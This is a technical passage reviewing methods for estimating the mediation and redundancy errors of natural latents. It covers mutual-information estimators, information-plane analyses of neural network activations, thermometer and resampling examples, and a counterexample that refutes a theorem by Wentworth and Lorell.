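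For images, a common method is to draw a class label and then pick two different images from that class at random. The images are independent given the label, and if each image determines its label, the label is an exact natural latent. The mutual information between the images then equals the entropy of the label, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common digits.

Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, used a variant with adjustable mutual information. They drew two correlated bits and replaced each bit with a matching image of a handwritten 0 or 1, or a matching protein embedding, a list of 1024 numbers that a language model computes from a protein's sequence. They made 200 datasets of each kind, with true mutual information ranging from 0 to 1 bit. Each image dataset had 5000 pairs, and each embedding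 dataset had 4402.

MINE and InfoNCE almost always returned zero on the protein data. KSG ranked the datasets well but underestimated their mutual information, by different amounts for images and proteins. Gowri and colleagues' method, LMI, came close to the true values on both. It uses half the data to train networks that compress each observable to eight numbers that help reconstruct the other observable. It then compresses the other half of the data with these networks and applies KSG to the result.

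Compression helps when only a few dimensions of each observable are related. In a test with normal variables that shared 1 bit through a single pair of dimensions, Gowri and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed to come within 0.1 bits of the true value. With up to 10,000 samples, KSG failed once the variables had 13 dimensions, MINE at 25 and InfoNCE at 37. LMI needed at most 4000 samples in up to 50 dimensions. When every dimension carried part of the dependence, LMI lost its advantage.

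On real protein pairs, LMI estimated about 2.8 bits of mutual information between ligands and their receptors and 0.8 bits between kinases and their targets. It estimated almost zero for shuffled pairs. If the ligand-receptor estimate is right, any latent that mediates perfectly between ligand and receptor embeddings must have at least 2.8 bits of entropy. The shuffled pairs show that LMI doesn't produce spurious estimates of dependence here, but they don't test whether 2.8 bits is accurate.

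### Early stopping and low-dimensional dependence

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, studied how to use InfoNCE and similar estimators on small datasets. As training continues, the critic begins to memorize its training pairs. The estimate on those pairs keeps rising past the true value, while the estimate on held-out pairs rises and then collapses. Their rule is to stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point, because the held-out estimate is usually too low. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) uses the same rule.

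They also repeat the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data, down to tenths. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extrapolate to an infinite sample. If the trend curves too much, they report that the estimate is unreliable.

Their main test passes ten pairs of correlated variables, which share 4 bits in total, through random neural networks to produce observables with 500 dimensions each. They ran several other estimators on the same data:

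| Estimator | 256 pairs (bits) | 16,384 pairs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with stopping and extrapolation | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| f-DIME, which estimates the density ratio directly | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| LMI | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| MINDE, conditional version | failed | 131 |
| True value | 4 | 4 |

KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits. LMI did poorly here, although it succeeded on proteins and digits, where the shared information was a single bit that was easy to read from either observable. A method's record on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy on another. The first row is impressive for so few samples, but with 16,384 pairs the estimate is still 0.3 bits too low and its interval excludes the true value. That error is larger than many mediation errors an analyst would want to measure.

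The same procedure usually matched or improved on plain InfoNCE in the 40 tasks of Czyż and colleagues. With normal variables of 50 dimensions, it gave 1.60 ± 0.03 nats against a true value of 1.62, where plain InfoNCE gave 1.4. But for a spiral in three dimensions, it gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats against a true value of 1.02, and this estimate still passed the curvature check. A network with 256 units per layer instead of 16 raised the estimate to 0.99 ± 0.05. The intervals cover variation between samples but not the error from using too simple a critic.

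Abdelaleem and colleagues are explicit that their method depends on low-dimensional dependence. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 pairs of variables instead of ten, InfoNCE recovered only part of it from about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, no estimate was reliable. For normal variables with d pairs, each with correlation ρ, they derive a minimum sample size for detecting any dependence:

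N > d(1 − ρ)²/(2ρ²).

For the three cases this is about 1, 550 and 18,000 samples, and an accurate estimate takes many more.

The dependence left by a good latent may well be diffuse. In the earlier example of two patches, each of 3072 numbers had a residual correlation of 0.02 with its match, which gave a mediation error of 0.89 bits. According to the formula, a method that has to discover which numbers are related needs at least 3.7 million photographs. An analyst who already knows to compare matching numbers could average their residual products and detect the dependence with about a hundred.

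Results on real images were mixed. For pairs of digits with the same label, one rotated and the other covered in noise, Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits of mutual information from 16,384 pairs. The label's entropy is 3.32 bits, although the heaviest noise may hide some digits and lower the true mutual information. For colour photographs from 100 classes, a pretrained image network with a newly trained critic gave about 4 bits, far below the label's 6.64 bits. The label mediates by construction, so if the estimate is accurate, the missing 2.6 bits are redundancy error, equal to H(Λ|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1). Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the gap to classes that look alike.

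### Diffusion models and the 2026 comparison

MINDE uses a diffusion model to learn the score, the gradient of the log density, which points from a noisy value towards more probable ones. It estimates the score of X1 at every noise level, once given X2 and once without it. In the simplest case, the mutual information is half the integral over noise levels of the average squared difference between the two scores.

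This estimate has no built-in upper limit, but it is biased upward when the true value is small. If X1 and X2 are independent, the two scores should be identical. MINDE squares any difference between their estimation errors, so the difference always raises the estimate. An analyst can adapt MINDE to estimate mediation error by conditioning both scores on Λ, but the estimate for a perfect mediator would then consist entirely of this bias.

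*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared all three families and found that none was best in every setting. MINDE did best when the mutual information was high and spread over many dimensions. In a test with 64 dimensions and a true mutual information of 128 nats, it estimated about 100 nats for normal variables. Rescaling each variable to be uniform leaves the mutual information unchanged, but it reduced MINDE's estimate to only 50 nats. KSG was the most accurate in low dimensions and needed by far the least computation.

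For pairs of images from the same class, with a true value of 2.3 nats, the errors were:

| Data | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, raw pixels | too slow | 0.40 | too slow | 0.51 |
| Colour photographs, compressed to 16 numbers | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Colour photographs, compressed to 512 numbers | too slow | 0.02 | 0.03 | unstable |

MINE failed completely on the raw colour photographs. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators, which in theory should learn this compression without help.

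As with binned observables, a lower bound on the mediation error for compressed patches is also valid for the originals, but a network trained to recognize bikes may discard the lighting or texture that the patches still share once the colour is known. Compressing Λ is worse, because it can create mediation error, as rounding the temperature did.

### Subtracting two estimates

The chain rule offers an easy way to turn any of these methods into an estimator of mediation error:

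I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2,Λ) − I(X1;Λ).

Unfortunately, this works worst for good natural latents, because redundancy makes I(X1;Λ) large and mediation makes the difference between I(X1;X2,Λ) and I(X1;Λ) small. In the thermometer example, I(X1;Λ) is 11.2 bits. If the errors of the two thermometers have a correlation of 0.9, I(X1;X2,Λ) is 12.4 bits. InfoNCE with a batch of 128 returns at most 7 bits for each, so the estimated difference can be about zero when the true difference is 1.2 bits. Avoiding this ceiling would take batches of more than 5000. MINE has no ceiling, but by Song and Ermon's formula it needs at least 240,000 shuffled pairs for I(X1;Λ) and 550,000 for I(X1;X2,Λ) to reduce the standard deviation of each estimate to 0.1 nats.

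Even if both terms are lower bounds, their difference is not a bound in either direction. McAllester and Stratos's own estimator has the same weakness, because it subtracts one predictive model's log loss from another's. To estimate the mediation error, an analyst would train one model to predict X1 from Λ and another to predict X1 from Λ and X2, then subtract the second loss from the first.

Log loss has no ln N ceiling, so this method can measure large amounts of information. But a small relative error in the loss can be large in bits. If a model needs 3 bits for each of the 3072 numbers in a patch, its total loss is 9216 bits, and an excess of 0.01% over the true entropy is about 0.9 bits.

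A neural estimator can avoid subtraction by applying the Donsker–Varadhan bound directly to the mediation error. The critic then has to distinguish real rows from rows in which X2 is a fresh draw from P(X2|Λ). If the analyst's sampler draws from some other distribution q(X2|Λ), the critic measures

I(X1;X2|Λ) + E[D(P(X2|Λ)‖q(X2|Λ))],

so errors in the sampler look like a failure of mediation. For example, an analyst might replace each X2 with the value from the row whose Λ is closest. With 1000 thermometer readings over 100°C, that row is typically 0.05°C away, five times the error of a reading. The extra term is then about 1.5 bits, even if the temperature mediates perfectly. On the same 1000 rows, conditional KSG would return almost zero whether or not the temperature mediates.

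### A lower bound within each value of the latent

If Λ has few values, an analyst can avoid both subtraction and sampling by using InfoNCE separately for each value. For the bikes, every batch would contain photographs with the same paint colour. The critic then can't use colour to find the matching patch, and any performance above chance is evidence of mediation error.

Small batches are best for a guarantee. Suppose the analyst puts 10,000 held-out photographs into 5000 pairs of the same colour, and a classifier picks which of two second patches belongs to a given first patch. If its probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9, the losses span 2.2 nats and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.038 nats. With 95% confidence, the mediation error for that mix of colours is at least

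ln 2 − (average loss) − 0.038 nats.

This can't exceed 0.55 nats (0.79 bits), but that is enough to reject many latents. When the remaining dependence is weak, a choice between two patches captures only about half of it, so the smallest error this test can reliably detect is a little over 0.08 nats (0.11 bits). Batches of 128 would capture almost all of the dependence, but 10,000 photographs make only 78 such batches, and with probabilities as low as 0.001 the margin would be about 1 nat.

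## Activations of a trained neural network: choosing a quantity that is finite

Candidate latents are easy to get from a trained neural network. Each layer takes in numbers and outputs new ones, called activations, one for each neuron. The candidate Λ might be the activation of a single neuron, or the activation along a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the activations in a layer. The observables might be groups of neurons or patches of the input image. An analyst can run the network on any input and record every activation to many decimal places.

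That precision makes both errors meaningless. Computed from exact activations, they are usually zero or infinite, whatever the network has learned.

### Exact activations identify the input

Suppose a neuron receives a normally distributed number x, multiplies it by a nonzero weight w and outputs tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Different values of x give different outputs, so the output determines x exactly. Because x is continuous, the mutual information between x and the output is infinite. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that if a network's input is continuous and its neurons use tanh or a similar function, the mutual information between the input and any hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The theorem excludes ReLU,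 which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, because the zeros can destroy information.

On a fixed dataset of N different inputs, the mutual information between inputs and activations is finite, but it is log N both before and after training. This is because a tanh network almost always produces different activations for each input.

The two errors have the same problem. Consider a tanh network with two continuous inputs, and let X1 and X2 be two pairs of neurons in its first layer. Each pair normally determines both inputs. If Λ is the activation along some direction, fixing Λ leaves one continuous degree of freedom, which each pair determines exactly, so the mediation error is infinite. But in a dataset of 10,000 inputs, each value of Λ appears only once and identifies its row. Computed from these samples, the mediation error and H(Λ|Xi) are both zero, so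 even a direction chosen at random looks like a perfect natural latent.

Rounding Λ makes the redundancy error finite, as it did for temperature. The mediation error is still infinite, because the two pairs share infinitely many bits within each rounded value of Λ. Making it finite requires rounding the observables or adding noise to them too, and its value then depends on the amount of rounding or noise.

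### The dispute over information planes

A dispute about how networks learn showed how much this choice matters. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained a small tanh network to sort 4096 patterns of 12 bits into two classes. They divided the range of each activation into 30 equal intervals and plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the label in an "information plane". During training, the information about the input rose and then fell. They suggested that this fall, which they called compression, explains why networks perform well on new data.

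Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced the result and then replaced tanh with ReLU. With 100 intervals, the ReLU layers showed no compression. They explained the difference with a single neuron like the one above. For a standard normal input, the rounded output of tanh(wx) carries these amounts of information:

| Weight w | 30 intervals (bits) | 300 intervals (bits) |
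|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

As the weight grows, most outputs fall into the two end intervals, so the measured information drops towards 1 bit, even though the exact output still determines x. With ReLU and intervals of fixed width, positive outputs spread over more intervals, and each doubling of a large weight adds about half a bit to the measured information.

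Saxe and colleagues also objected that the intervals are not part of the network, so two networks that compute the same function can have different amounts of information in their rounded activations. For example, if we multiply the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, the network's output stays the same. But with intervals of fixed width, each neuron's rounded activation can carry up to 3.3 bits more. The same change would alter the mediation and redundancy errors of a latent in that layer.

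Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and they presented a ReLU network that did compress. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used intervals adapted to the distribution of activations, and found that fixed intervals consistently underestimated compression in a ReLU network.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true mutual information in the original tanh network is always 12 bits, the logarithm of 4096. The rise and fall therefore came entirely from the rounding. They argued that rounded information measures clustering, because more inputs of the same class share an interval as training moves them closer together. The interval width determines which clusters this detects. *On Information Plane Analyses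 of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) illustrates this with a layer whose inputs form separate clusters. Intervals a little wider than the spacing within a cluster reveal the clusters, but when they are wider than the gaps between clusters, most inputs fall into one interval and the information appears close to zero.

To define a finite quantity that is a property of the network, Goldfeld and colleagues added normal noise with standard deviation β to every hidden neuron during and after training. The information in their noisy tanh network fell as the clusters tightened. When they constrained the weights so that fewer neurons reached the flat ends of tanh, this compression almost vanished but test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%, so good performance does not require compression.

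Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, instead built rounding into the network by training with activations limited to 256 levels. They could then calculate the information on the dataset exactly, without measurement error. On the original task, the last hidden layer compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer compressed with ReLU. A narrow ReLU network trained on handwritten digits did show small compression phases. The original finding was therefore not just an artefact of rounding after training, though the critics were right that some networks do not compress. The researchers acknowledge that they did not settle how general compression is.

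### Choosing the scale

Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments suggest that one way to choose a scale is to use the most noise that the network tolerates. Their classifier of handwritten digits made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with β = 0.1, 86 with β = 0.2 and 2200 with β = 0.5. Activations in this network range from −1 to 1, and differences much smaller than 0.1 evidently matter little for classification. An analyst could therefore set β to 0.1 and ignore dependence at finer scales.

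This requires training a new network with noise, although Goldfeld and colleagues found that small amounts of noise left the learned representations similar. The analyst may also need a larger β than would be best for the network's performance, because estimation takes more samples when there is less noise. For a small tanh network, Goldfeld and colleagues' theorem required four billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats. They used four million after checking that more samples did not change the estimate.

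Coarse rounding does not solve this problem for large groups of neurons. When Goldfeld and colleagues reduced each activation in the digit classifier to its sign, almost every one of 10,000 images still had a unique pattern. If an observable contains that many neurons, the plug-in redundancy error is zero for any rounded direction, as it was for raw sequences of coin flips. The analyst can use smaller groups or bound the redundancy error with a probe's held-out loss.

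### Redundancy in a digit classifier

In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) measured redundancy in a classifier of handwritten digits that was small enough for exact calculation. Three of its hidden layers had five neurons each. Activations were limited to eight levels, and the network randomly rounded each one to one of the two nearest levels. Each of these layers therefore had at most 8⁵ = 32,768 activation patterns. They treated the 60,000 training images as the whole population, so their results are exact for those images but do not cover new ones.

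Their average degree of redundancy takes each neuron as an observable and the digit's label as Λ:

r = Σ I(Xi;Λ) / I(X1, ..., Xn;Λ).

The quantity r ranges from 0 to n. With three exact copies of the label, r is 3. If the label is 1 when an odd number of three fair bits are 1, no single bit gives any information about the label, so r is 0.

When the whole layer determines the label, the denominator is H(Λ), and the average deterministic redundancy error is H(Λ)(1 − r/n). For ten equally common digits, H(Λ) is 3.32 bits, so r = 3 in a five-neuron layer would mean an average error of 1.33 bits per neuron. Rounding each neuron's activation to eight levels limits how redundant the label can appear, because each neuron then carries at most 3 bits and its error is at least 0.32 bits.

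Gutknecht and colleagues also define an average degree of vulnerability,

v = Σ I(Xi;Λ | all the others) / I(X1, ..., Xn;Λ).

Its numerator is the sum of the weak stochastic redundancy errors. Vulnerability fell in all three layers during each of the ten training runs. At the end of training, the two deeper layers had higher redundancy than the first. These trends also appeared with six and ten levels, which supports their direction, but the values in bits still depend on the rounding.

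A neuron's weak redundancy error equals the rise in log loss when an analyst disables that neuron and refits the best possible predictor of the label to the rest. A trained network is not refitted when it loses a neuron, so the damage can be greater. When Gutknecht and colleagues set single neurons to zero, test accuracy fell by between 2.8% and 16.9% on average, depending on the layer, and neurons with larger errors tended to cause larger drops (a rank correlation of 0.72). They then trained networks with one random neuron of a layer disabled on every pass. This reduced the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold, and losing one of its neurons then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3%.

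Both measures are averages, so they can hide large differences between observables. Gutknecht and colleagues give an example with a two-bit target. The first bit records whether X1 and X2 differ, and X3 and X4 are both copies of the second bit. Both averages are 1, the same as when a single observable carries all the information. Supporting a claim that Λ is redundant therefore requires the error for each observable.

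They do not report a mediation error, although TC(X|Λ) could be calculated from the same patterns and labels. This error could be large even if the label were highly redundant. For example, if all five neurons respond more weakly to faint handwriting, their activations remain dependent even when the digit is known.

### Finding a signal and then checking it

Wentworth was asked how to find natural latents in a large language model such as Llama. He said he expects the typical workflow to be finding an internal signal by any available method, then checking whether it satisfies the conditions over some choice of variables.

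Sparse autoencoders are a popular source of such signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports both the mediation and redundancy errors of these features, or of any other activations. Among the closest work, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs to select features while controlling the false discovery rate.

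*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders trained from different random seeds. For a small language model, about 35% of one autoencoder's features had no match in several others. That figure measures agreement between training runs, not redundancy across observables. A feature that appears in only one run could still be a natural latent, and the other runs might represent it as a combination of several features.

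A reader asked Wentworth whether the second step would be mainly empirical (independence tests on sampled data) or mechanistic (a derivation from the model's structure). Wentworth called this a big open question.

Sampling works on any network, even if nobody understands its weights, and it measures the errors on the inputs the analyst cares about. But it can miss rare failures, such as a dependence between two groups of neurons that appears on only one input in a million. The reader therefore suggested that a mechanistic check would be better for establishing robustness against deliberately chosen inputs.

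Structure can sometimes settle mediation without any samples. In Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy networks, each neuron adds its own independent noise to a function of the previous layer. Given the whole previous layer, the neurons in the next one are therefore independent, and the mediation error is exactly zero for every distribution of inputs. A single direction is harder, because both groups of neurons usually depend on other directions too. Suppose

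X1 = Λ + bU + noise, and X2 = Λ + bU + noise,

where U is another direction, independent of Λ and with a standard normal distribution, and the two noise terms are independent with standard deviation β. Given Λ, the observables have correlation b²/(b² + β²). If b is 0.03, the mediation error is 0.005 bits for β = 0.1 but 1.2 bits for β = 0.01. The analyst can calculate this from the weights, but the answer still depends on the noise scale.

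The calculation also assumes a distribution for U, which the weights do not supply. The weights provide even less information if the observables are patches of a photograph, because whether two patches both reveal the colour of a bike depends on bikes and cameras. The analyst therefore needs data to measure the redundancy error.

Simple summaries of the weights are also a poor substitute for measurement. In the three layers of the digit classifier, the size of a neuron's incoming weights had rank correlations of 0.36, −0.25 and 0.27 with the damage from removing the neuron. The correlations for its weak redundancy error were 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83. It is more promising to use the network's structure to identify the other directions that affect both groups of neurons, then measure on real inputs how much those directions still vary once Λ is fixed.

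## Using observables as the latent: thermometer readings, triples and resampling

One of the columns in a dataset may be a candidate latent. If three thermometers sit in the same water bath, the third reading might explain why the first two agree, and the analyst doesn't need a model to compute it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, suggested scanning datasets for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

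To see why such a triple is interesting, let X3 be the latent. The scan measures

I(X1;X2|X3), I(X3;X2|X1) and I(X3;X1|X2).

The first is the mediation error of X3, and the other two are its stochastic redundancy errors. The scan does not measure the deterministic errors, which can be large because X3 has its own noise. For triples that pass, Wentworth and Lorell propose a second step of finding the deterministic constraint that links the three variables.

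If a good latent Λ exists over three observables, the observables themselves will pass. Let ε_med be its mediation error and ε_red its largest strong stochastic redundancy error. Then

I(X1;X2|X3) ≤ I(X1;X2,Λ|X3) = I(X1;Λ|X3) + I(X1;X2|Λ,X3) ≤ ε_red + ε_med.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a version of this fact as the first step of a longer proof. The fact also implies that if I(X1;X2|X3) is at least 0.5 bits, the errors of every latent over these three observables add up to at least 0.5 bits.

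### Half a billion tests

A dataset with 1000 variables has 166,167,000 triples, and each triple needs three tests, for a total of 498,501,000. The main danger here is a false pass, but methods that control the false discovery rate limit false rejections. With 100 rows, a 5% test misses a partial correlation of 0.1 about 83% of the time.

Independent variables also pass. If all 1000 variables were unrelated, about 140 million triples would pass all three tests at the 5% level, with a latent that explains nothing because there is nothing to explain. The analyst should therefore start with the 499,500 pairs and keep only those that share a useful amount of information. The identity

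I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X3) = I(X1;X2|X3) − I(X1;X3|X2)

then removes many triples cheaply. If X1 shares 3 bits with X2 but only 1 bit with X3, then I(X1;X2|X3) is at least 2 bits and the triple fails.

Upper confidence limits are safer than tests. If the variables take few values, the earlier upper bound on mediation error can cover all 498,501,000 errors at once. Splitting the 5% failure probability among the errors makes the bound's sampling term only about 2.2 times as large. Even so, some of the triples that pass will be trivial, such as one thermometer's reading in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin.

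### Three thermometers

Suppose the temperature of the bath is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and each thermometer adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. Given the third reading, the temperature still has variance s²σ²/(s² + σ²), which is close to σ² when the thermometers are precise. The first two readings share this remaining variation, and each also has its own error of variance σ². Their correlation given the third reading is therefore

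s²/(2s² + σ²),

which approaches ½ as σ shrinks. The mediation error approaches −½ ln(1 − ¼) = 0.144 nats, or 0.21 bits. By symmetry, both stochastic redundancy errors have the same value. For s = 10°C:

| Thermometer error σ | Information shared by two readings (bits) | Correlation given the third | Each of the three errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| 1°C | 2.8 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
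| 0.1°C | 6.1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.01°C | 9.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

More precise thermometers do not reduce the errors. The third reading gives a closer estimate of the temperature, but the other two readings are now precise enough to detect the smaller remaining variation.

With a correlation of ½, an independence test on just 50 rows would therefore reject mediation for this triple about 96% of the time. Yet at σ = 0.01°C, the third reading accounts for about 98% of the information that the other two share. A scan that keeps only triples with no detectable dependence would discard a standard example of a natural latent.

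A fixed threshold just above 0.21 bits is no better, because it admits triples whose variables are barely related. Three normal variables with pairwise correlations of 0.3 have errors of only 0.04 bits, but each pair shares just 0.07 bits. Dividing each error by the shared information separates the two cases, giving 57% for the weakly correlated variables and 2% for the precise thermometers.

The second step of the proposal is harder for thermometers. If the analyst rounds every reading to the nearest degree, the three rounded values almost always agree, so they nearly satisfy a deterministic constraint. But the rounded value leaves about 4.1 bits of mediation error when σ is 0.01°C, as it did for two chunks of gas.

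### Averaging more readings

The analyst can improve mediation by using the average of m other readings as the latent. The average has an error variance of σ²/m, so the first two readings then share a remaining variance of about σ²/m, and their correlation falls to

(σ²/m)/(σ²/m + σ²) = 1/(m + 1).

For precise thermometers, this gives:

| Readings averaged | Correlation given the average | Mediation error (bits) | Each stochastic redundancy error (bits) |
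|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.085 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.49 |

Averaging more readings quickly reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy errors, because a single reading is less precise than the average. In the limit, the average becomes the temperature itself, which has no mediation error but has two redundancy errors of 0.5 bits each. The three errors sum to 1 bit for the exact temperature, compared with 0.62 bits for a single reading.

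Averaging ten readings for each of the three variables would have the same effect as using better thermometers, so all three errors would stay at 0.21 bits. Each pair of averages would, however, share about 1.7 bits more information than a pair of single readings.

### Computing the latent from the observables it should explain

The average must exclude X1 and X2. If the latent is their mean, (X1 + X2)/2, then the mean and X1 together determine X2, as with the exact frequencies of the die rolls. The correlation given the mean is therefore −1, and the mediation error is infinite. If the thermometers have errors of 0.01°C and record their readings in steps of 0.001°C, the mediation error is about 4.9 bits. Even readings from two unrelated baths become dependent given their mean, just as two coin flips become dependent given whether they match.

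Given the mean of n readings that include X1 and X2, the correlation between X1 and X2 is −1/(n − 1), which moves closer to zero as more readings are added. With three thermometers, the correlation is −½ given the mean of all three readings and +½ given the third reading alone. The mediation error is 0.21 bits in both cases.

The mean of the two observables fails because it is too precise. The temperature differs from this mean by a random error with standard deviation σ/√2, about 0.007°C here. If the analyst adds a fresh random error of that size to the mean, the result is distributed jointly with the two readings as the real temperature is, so it mediates perfectly. In general, a draw from P(Λ|X) has the same mediation and redundancy errors as Λ, but the most probable value of Λ may not.

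### Redrawing every observable

Adding that error requires knowing how the readings depend on the temperature. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* shows how to construct a latent when the analyst knows only the distribution of the observables. For each i, draw X′i from the distribution of Xi given all the other observables. The latent is the whole redrawn set X′, with

P(X′ = x′ | X = x) = ∏ P(Xi = x′i | all xj with j ≠ i).

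For example, suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To redraw the first batch, we sample a bias that fits the 1000 rolls in the other two, then simulate 500 new rolls with that bias. We redraw the other batches the same way, sampling a new bias each time. The redrawn rolls retain evidence about the die's bias but none of the accidental details of the originals.

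An earlier post, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, describes a related procedure that repeatedly redraws one randomly chosen variable. If the variables are genomes of the same species, a redrawn genome matches the others wherever they all agree. Where 10% of them have a mutation, the redrawn genome has it about 10% of the time. Only highly redundant information should survive many redraws.

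The 2024 post claims two results for X′. The first is that its strong redundancy error limits its mediation error, so the analyst has to check only redundancy. The second, called competitive optimality, applies to three or more observables. If any latent has errors ε_med and ε_red, then the strong redundancy error of X′ is at most

9ε_med + 7ε_red.

A large error for X′ therefore rules out every very good latent, including those nobody has thought of. In the comments on the post, Wentworth called this the method's main use and a somewhat atypical one. It could help someone design a toy environment with known natural latents and train a system in it. He had previously expected such calculations to be the central use.

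The post tests the method on 24 noisy readings of one normal variable, with errors half as large as the variable's standard deviation. The known latent had a strong redundancy error of 2.139 bits in this example. X′ has a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits and a mediation error of 0.001 bits, so it is about as good as the variable that generated the data. But the theorem excludes only latents with 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits. For a perfect mediator, this means a redundancy error below 0.30 bits, one-seventh of the known latent's.

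The inequality for triples gives a stronger result here without resampling. If we take one reading as X1 and divide the other 23 into groups of 11 and 12, the two groups have 1.21 bits of mutual information given X1, so ε_med + ε_red is at least 1.21 bits for every latent.

Resampling also requires the distribution of each observable given all the others. For normal variables, the analyst can compute these distributions from the covariance matrix. For patches of a photograph, the analyst would need a generative model that can fill in any missing patch, and errors in the model would change the latent. Using observed frequencies instead fails when no two rows match on the other observables, because the only recorded value for Xi is then the one in the same row, which makes X′ an exact copy of X.

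### The theorem that failed

A year later, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) kept the observables and resampled the latent instead. Let Λ′ be a draw from P(Λ|X2). Since Λ′ depends only on X2, one of its stochastic redundancy errors, I(Λ′;X1|X2), is zero. They claimed that if both errors of Λ are at most ε, the other error of Λ′ is at most 9ε. Their argument for the existence of deterministic latents relied on this theorem, but a later proof does not.

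In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood describe finding a fatal flaw while trying to improve the bound. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error of Λ′ could exceed any fixed multiple of ε.

For example, let X1 and X2 be the states of two alarms that are almost always off. The second alarm turns on with a tiny probability b, and when it does, the first turns on half the time. The first never turns on alone. If Λ = X1, the mediation error is zero and the only nonzero redundancy error is H(Λ|X2), which is b bits.

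Now redraw Λ from X2. When the second alarm is on, Λ′ is a fair coin flip. Sometimes Λ′ is therefore "on" although the first alarm is off, which someone who sees only the first alarm would consider almost impossible. The new error, I(Λ′;X2|X1), is about b × (¼ log₂(1/b) + 0.36) bits:

| Probability b | New error divided by old error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| 1 in a million | 5.3 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10.3 |
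| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 75 |

The ratio grows without limit as b approaches zero. (The theorem assumes that every combination has positive probability, but giving the missing ones much smaller probabilities barely changes these figures.)

The proof makes a mistake in how it handles small errors. Wentworth and Lorell first scaled all the errors down by replacing Λ with a constant most of the time. They then approximated each KL divergence by twice the squared Hellinger distance, for which ordinary geometry gives the factor of 9. But this approximation requires the two distributions to give each outcome similar probabilities, and scaling both probabilities down doesn't change their ratio. If an outcome has probability p under one distribution and a millionth of that under the other, it adds about 12.8p nats to the divergence but less than 2p to the approximation, however small p is.

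Their numerical search had suggested that the true factor was about 8. The strengthened counterexamples involve outcomes with probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰, where ordinary computer arithmetic is unreliable, so Gillen and Harwood used arbitrary-precision software. No sample would ever contain such an outcome. Even if b is one in a trillion, a billion rows have only about a 0.1% chance of containing an alarm, and without one the estimated errors are zero both before and after resampling. The counterexamples refute the theorem, but they do not show that resampling greatly increases errors that are large enough to measure. They also do not directly apply to the 2024 construction, which redraws the observables.

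### What survived

Wentworth and Lorell then proved a weaker result about applying both redundancy conditions in turn. Start with the joint distribution P of the observables and Λ, and define three alternatives that keep the observables and redraw Λ:

- Q draws Λ from P(Λ|X1).
- S draws Λ from P(Λ|X2).
- R takes X2, draws a new value of the first observable from P(X1|X2), and then draws Λ given that new value.

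The chaining inequality is

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

If both redundancy errors are 0.1 bits, applying the two conditions one after the other therefore moves the distribution by at most 0.2 bits.

In both R and S, the distribution of Λ depends only on X2, so D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). Averaging P(Λ|X1,X2) over X1 given X2 gives the distribution of Λ in S, and averaging P(Λ|X1) in the same way gives its distribution in R. Averaging cannot increase a KL divergence, so D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q).

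This does not repair the original theorem, because D(P‖R) weights outcomes by their original probabilities, while the redundancy error of Λ′ weights them by their probabilities after resampling. In the alarm example, Λ never differs from the first alarm under P, so outcomes where they differ add nothing to D(P‖R), which is only b bits.

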